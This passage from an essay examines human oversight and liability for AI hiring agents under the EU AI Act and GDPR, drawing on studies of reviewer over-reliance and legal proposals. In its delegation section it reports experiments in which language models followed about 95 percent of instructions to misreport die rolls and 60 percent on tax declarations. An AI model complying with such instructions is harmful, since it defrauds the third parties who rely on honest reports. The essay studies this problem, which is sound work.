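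### Which hiring tasks are high-risk

The Act looks at what a system is for, so one vacancy can involve several systems with different duties. The examples in the European Commission's *Employment* guidance show where the boundary lies:

| Task given to AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Flag discriminatory wording in the advertisement | No, it does not select anyone |
| Choose which social media users see the advertisement | Yes |
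| Acknowledge applications by email | No, a narrow procedural task |
| Organise the information in CVs into a searchable database | No, a narrow procedural task |
| Confirm a professional licence in an official register | No, a narrow procedural task |
| Score or rank applicants | Yes |
| Produce a risk rating from a background check | Yes |
| Schedule interviews | No, a narrow procedural task |

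High-risk hiring tasks can change who gets the job. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not take a system out of the high-risk category, according to *Employment Spotlight* by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. In the Commission's background-check example, people formally review the result, but in practice the rating largely determines which applicants advance.

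This distinction is sensible because it does not reward employers for adding a reviewer who changes nothing. It also gives them a reason to delegate hiring paperwork to AI agents and keep the selection of candidates for themselves.

### The 290 applicants nobody looks at

The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, already applies to the Dublin company. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes about people by itself, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

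The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) makes it harder for an employer to avoid Article 22 by having software produce only a score and leaving the decision to a person. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so the article protects people even if they never complain.

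The Dublin recruiter reads ten CVs, and the other 290 applicants are rejected without anyone reading theirs. For them, the agent's score looks very much like the decision. A judge might distinguish this from the German case, where one company passed a score to another and the court was partly concerned that the borrower could not find out from either how it was produced. Relying on that difference would still be risky for an employer.

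Article 22 has three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent is doubtful here, since someone who wants the job can hardly refuse. Necessity is more plausible for a very large employer. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accept that a business with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. But a recruiter can review 300 CVs in 25 hours, at five minutes each. If an employer relies on consent or necessity, a rejected applicant can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result.

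Under the same guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If a recruiter really makes the decision, the process can therefore fall outside Article 22, even though the software remains high-risk under the AI Act.

Reading a few rejected CVs would not achieve this. If the agent has wrongly rejected six people and the recruiter reads 20 of the 290 rejected CVs at random, she has only about a 35 percent chance of finding at least one of the six. The company could instead have the agent list the facts from every CV, such as experience, languages and driving licence, and let her choose from all 300. That would take her five hours at a minute each. She would still depend on the agent to copy the facts correctly, but checking copied facts is much easier than checking a score.

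Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a wider revision of EU digital rules. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the plan, the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states later dropped that part. The negotiations on data protection were continuing in July.

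### Why a person should answer at all

One argument for legally requiring the recruiter, even if the agent scores CVs at least as well as she does, is that penalties influence people. She can lose her job, and the company can lose money. In Silicon Continent, Garicano gives the example of Sonos, a loudspeaker maker whose chief executive lost his job after a failed product launch, and the company moved on. A company can withdraw an agent after a bad result, which may prevent the next one. But an agent has no salary or career to lose, so the threat of withdrawal gives it little reason to take care beforehand.

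An employment tribunal can also question a recruiter under oath about her reasons, compare her answers with her notes and punish her for lying, none of which it can do with a language model. The ability to give reasons is a weaker argument for human oversight, because recruiters also invent flattering reasons for their choices and a language model can produce a fluent explanation of any score.

The argument about authority is stronger. An advertisement for a lettings assistant might require two years' experience in property without specifying whether running a hostel counts, so someone has to decide. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore use the term "residual decision rights" for the authority to decide matters that weren't specified in advance. The manager on Garicano's building site needs these rights to settle who gets the wall first. Garicano also sees meetings partly as rituals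 that show people the process was fair. An applicant with hostel experience may accept a refusal more readily from someone who heard her case. AI does not have this standing yet, and Garicano points out that the company registers, professional licences and courts that support such standing took centuries to develop.

People also control whether and how a company uses an agent. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, point out that engineers call software "autonomous" when it runs without a prompt at every step, while many philosophers use the word for someone who can adopt and follow moral principles. A company that blames a failure on a system's autonomy confuses the two meanings and draws attention away from the people who chose the system's goal, permissions and users. In Dublin, those people are the managers who bought the software and decided that the recruiter would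 see only ten names.

### Blame without control

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the best-known difficulty with holding people responsible for what machines do in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally do this only if those people could control the machine and foresee its behavior. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its user could have predicted. Matthias concluded that we must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what the machines do.

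The gap in responsibility for the hiring software is smaller than it looks. Anyone could predict that the agent would misjudge some applicants, even if nobody could predict that it would mark down a particular applicant for time out of work. Moral blame for a particular mistake may require foresight of something like it, but liability does not have to. Employers have long paid for staff mistakes that they could not have foreseen individually.

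The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite problem, where one person gets too much blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that buckles in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Her cases include the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disengaged and the confused pilots lost control. A later example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment.

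The recruiter could easily end up in the same position. If the company gives her two hours to oversee 300 applications, she has 24 seconds for each. She puts her name to the shortlist, but she did not choose the software or the time limit.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, objects to the rules themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable because an agency can point to the human supposedly in charge. Green would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight.

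The AI Act partly addresses his criticism, since it also sets requirements for high-risk systems on data quality, accuracy and testing. But Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to correct a system, so a provider could comply with it while selling software that users hardly ever correct.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Recruiters seem to pay less attention when their AI is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 CVs each with the help of AI. Those who received higher-quality AI spent less time on the CVs and judged them less accurately than those who received lower-quality AI. In this experiment, the recruiters' carelessness cancelled the benefit of the better AI.

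Reviewers can also adopt a system's biases. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose among candidates for 16 occupations, with and without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time. Taking a test of their unconscious associations beforehand made them 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit stereotypes. So awareness of bias, which Article 14 relies on, may help a little. Participants were not filling real jobs, and people might try harder if they were.

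The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI's predictions too little weight, so over-reliance cannot be assumed and has to be measured for each kind of work. It may also depend on how a company presents the AI to its staff.

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of presenting AI as an employee. They gave 1,261 managers in human resources and finance job descriptions or budgets that contained deliberate errors. Each manager had 20 minutes to review five documents, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. The documents were identical, but the researchers told some managers that an AI tool had written them, some that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had, and some that a human employee had.

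Across all the managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The careless reviewing that Aquino described appeared only among the 23 percent whose own organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational charts:

| Managers whose organisations list AI agents | Effect of "AI employee" compared with "AI tool" |
|---|---|
| Errors caught | 7 percentage points fewer (16%) |
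| Requests for further review | 22 points more (44%) |
| Responsibility the managers assigned to themselves | about 9 points less |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | about 8 points more |

Some summaries leave out this restriction. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) gives similar figures, with 18 percent fewer errors caught, as if they applied to all the managers. Three of the paper's four authors work at BCG's research institute. The subgroup is also small, with about 290 managers, or fewer than 100 for each label, if everyone surveyed took part. These managers more often worked at large firms and in technology or finance, so the chart may not be why they reacted differently.

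The percentages imply that managers in this subgroup caught about 44 percent of the errors when they thought a tool had written the documents, and about 37 percent when they thought an AI employee had. They missed more than half in both cases, which matters more than the label. An employer who relies on one manager's approval should expect many errors to get through.

The extra requests for review could make up for some of the lost attention. Suppose a second reviewer catches the same share of errors as the first, and that managers ask for one 50 percent of the time with the tool and 72 percent with the AI employee, as the figures imply. The two together would then catch

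- 0.44 + 0.50 × 0.56 × 0.44 = 56 percent with the tool
- 0.37 + 0.72 × 0.63 × 0.37 = 54 percent with the AI employee

That gives nearly the same result but takes more of the second reviewer's time. It also fails if the second reviewer checks less carefully because someone has already looked.

In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a manager describes an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong, people in the organization ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" The researchers object that responsibility belongs with the people who deployed the agent. A simple remedy is to put a person's name next to the agent's on the org chart.

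### Giving a goal instead of an order

People in charge of an agent may also behave worse themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 597 people to report ten rolls of a die and paid them one cent per point. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. The researchers randomly assigned participants to report the rolls themselves or have a machine do it.

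| Who reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine, told what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A machine, trained on examples the participant chose | about 50% |
| A machine, set on a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half of those offered a machine used it, and they showed the same pattern. The 15 percent figure comes from a strict measure, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest and even one notch away counted as partial cheating. But the main results also held when the researchers measured how much people overstated the rolls.

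Instructions in ordinary language led to much less cheating than the dial, probably because writing "report a six" feels more like lying than turning a dial towards profit. In a further study with 390 people, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and participants did not clearly ask machines for more of it than they asked human agents.

However, language models were much more likely than human agents to follow instructions to cheat. The human agents followed between 25 and 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though the researchers paid them to comply. The models followed about 95 percent in the die-rolling task and 60 percent in a task about declaring income for tax. A general reminder about fairness had little effect on three of the four models. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of each user's instructions, worked best. The four models,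 which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date. Newer ones may refuse more often, but the finding about people and dials does not depend on the model.

When a company replaces junior staff with agents, it may therefore lose people who would have refused a bad order. It also becomes easier to give a bad order without quite meaning to. The head of lettings would probably not tell a human assistant to reject women in their early thirties, but he might tell an agent to find people likely to stay for five years and not ask how it chose. The experiments measured small lies for money, so applying their results to discrimination is a guess. The company could guard against such discrimination by giving the agent written criteria that the head of lettings would be willing to defend to an applicant, such as a driving licence and a year's experience with customers.

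### Making the organisation answer

The experiments support much of Green's criticism, but an employer can test its own oversight. The letting company could take 20 CVs from people who turned out to be good employees, change the names, set the software to score them badly and mix them in with the real applications. If the recruiter selects 15 of them despite their low scores, her review is worth paying for. If she selects only two, the company needs a different process, regardless of the duties in her job description.

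The organisation has more reason to run such a test if it pays for the errors itself. Making it liable also addresses much of Elish's concern, because the managers who set the time limit can no longer pass the whole cost to the recruiter. The recruiter should still answer for what she could control, such as approving a shortlist without opening it.

European law does this only in part. Once Article 26 applies, regulators will be able to fine a company that breaches it up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. For a small business, the limit is the lower of the two. But the fines go to the state, and a rejected applicant has to seek compensation under data protection or equality law. Medsker and Virmani note that the Commission has withdrawn a planned directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused harm. A new directive on defective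 products covers software sold after 9 December 2026, but it provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a lost job.

Other approaches put the liability elsewhere:

| Approach | Who would answer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider and deployer, to a regulator | Oversight duties start in December 2027 |
| California's AB 316 | Whoever developed, modified or used the AI | In force since January 2026 |
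| SAFE AI Act, a US proposal | The developer, for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |
| Legal personhood | The agent, out of its own assets | Proposal |

California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law is useful mainly because it keeps the dispute focused on what people did. Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would presumably fail under it. The law does not make anyone automatically liable, so an employer can still argue that it took reasonable care, that the rejection had another cause or that the software company shares the fault.

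The SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable for harm their models cause to third parties without anyone intending it, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The economic argument is that the developer can often fix a fault most cheaply. Suppose a hiring system has 500 customers and a fault that costs the developer €50,000 to find and remove, or €100 per customer. If each customer had to test for it separately at €2,000, they would spend €1 million in total. But the developer cannot know that the Dublin company gave its recruiter only two hours, or that the job doesn't really require a driving licence. Developer liability therefore makes much more sense for faults in the system than for how an employer uses it.

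Legal personhood would let an applicant sue the agent itself. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year. Supporters point out that companies are legal persons even though nobody thinks they have minds, and that a registered agent could at least be required to hold money to compensate people it harms. Personhood might also help when an agent has no identifiable owner, the problem that *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* emphasizes most.

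In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson responded to such proposals by warning that people would use artificial persons to avoid liability, and that victims could be left with nobody to sue who can pay. The letting company, for example, could register its hiring agent as a separate person with €1,000 in the bank and refer every complaint to it. The comparison with companies is also limited, because a court can disqualify a company's directors or send them to prison. To make sure victims are compensated, lawmakers can require the letting company to insure its agent, as they already require car owners to insure their cars.
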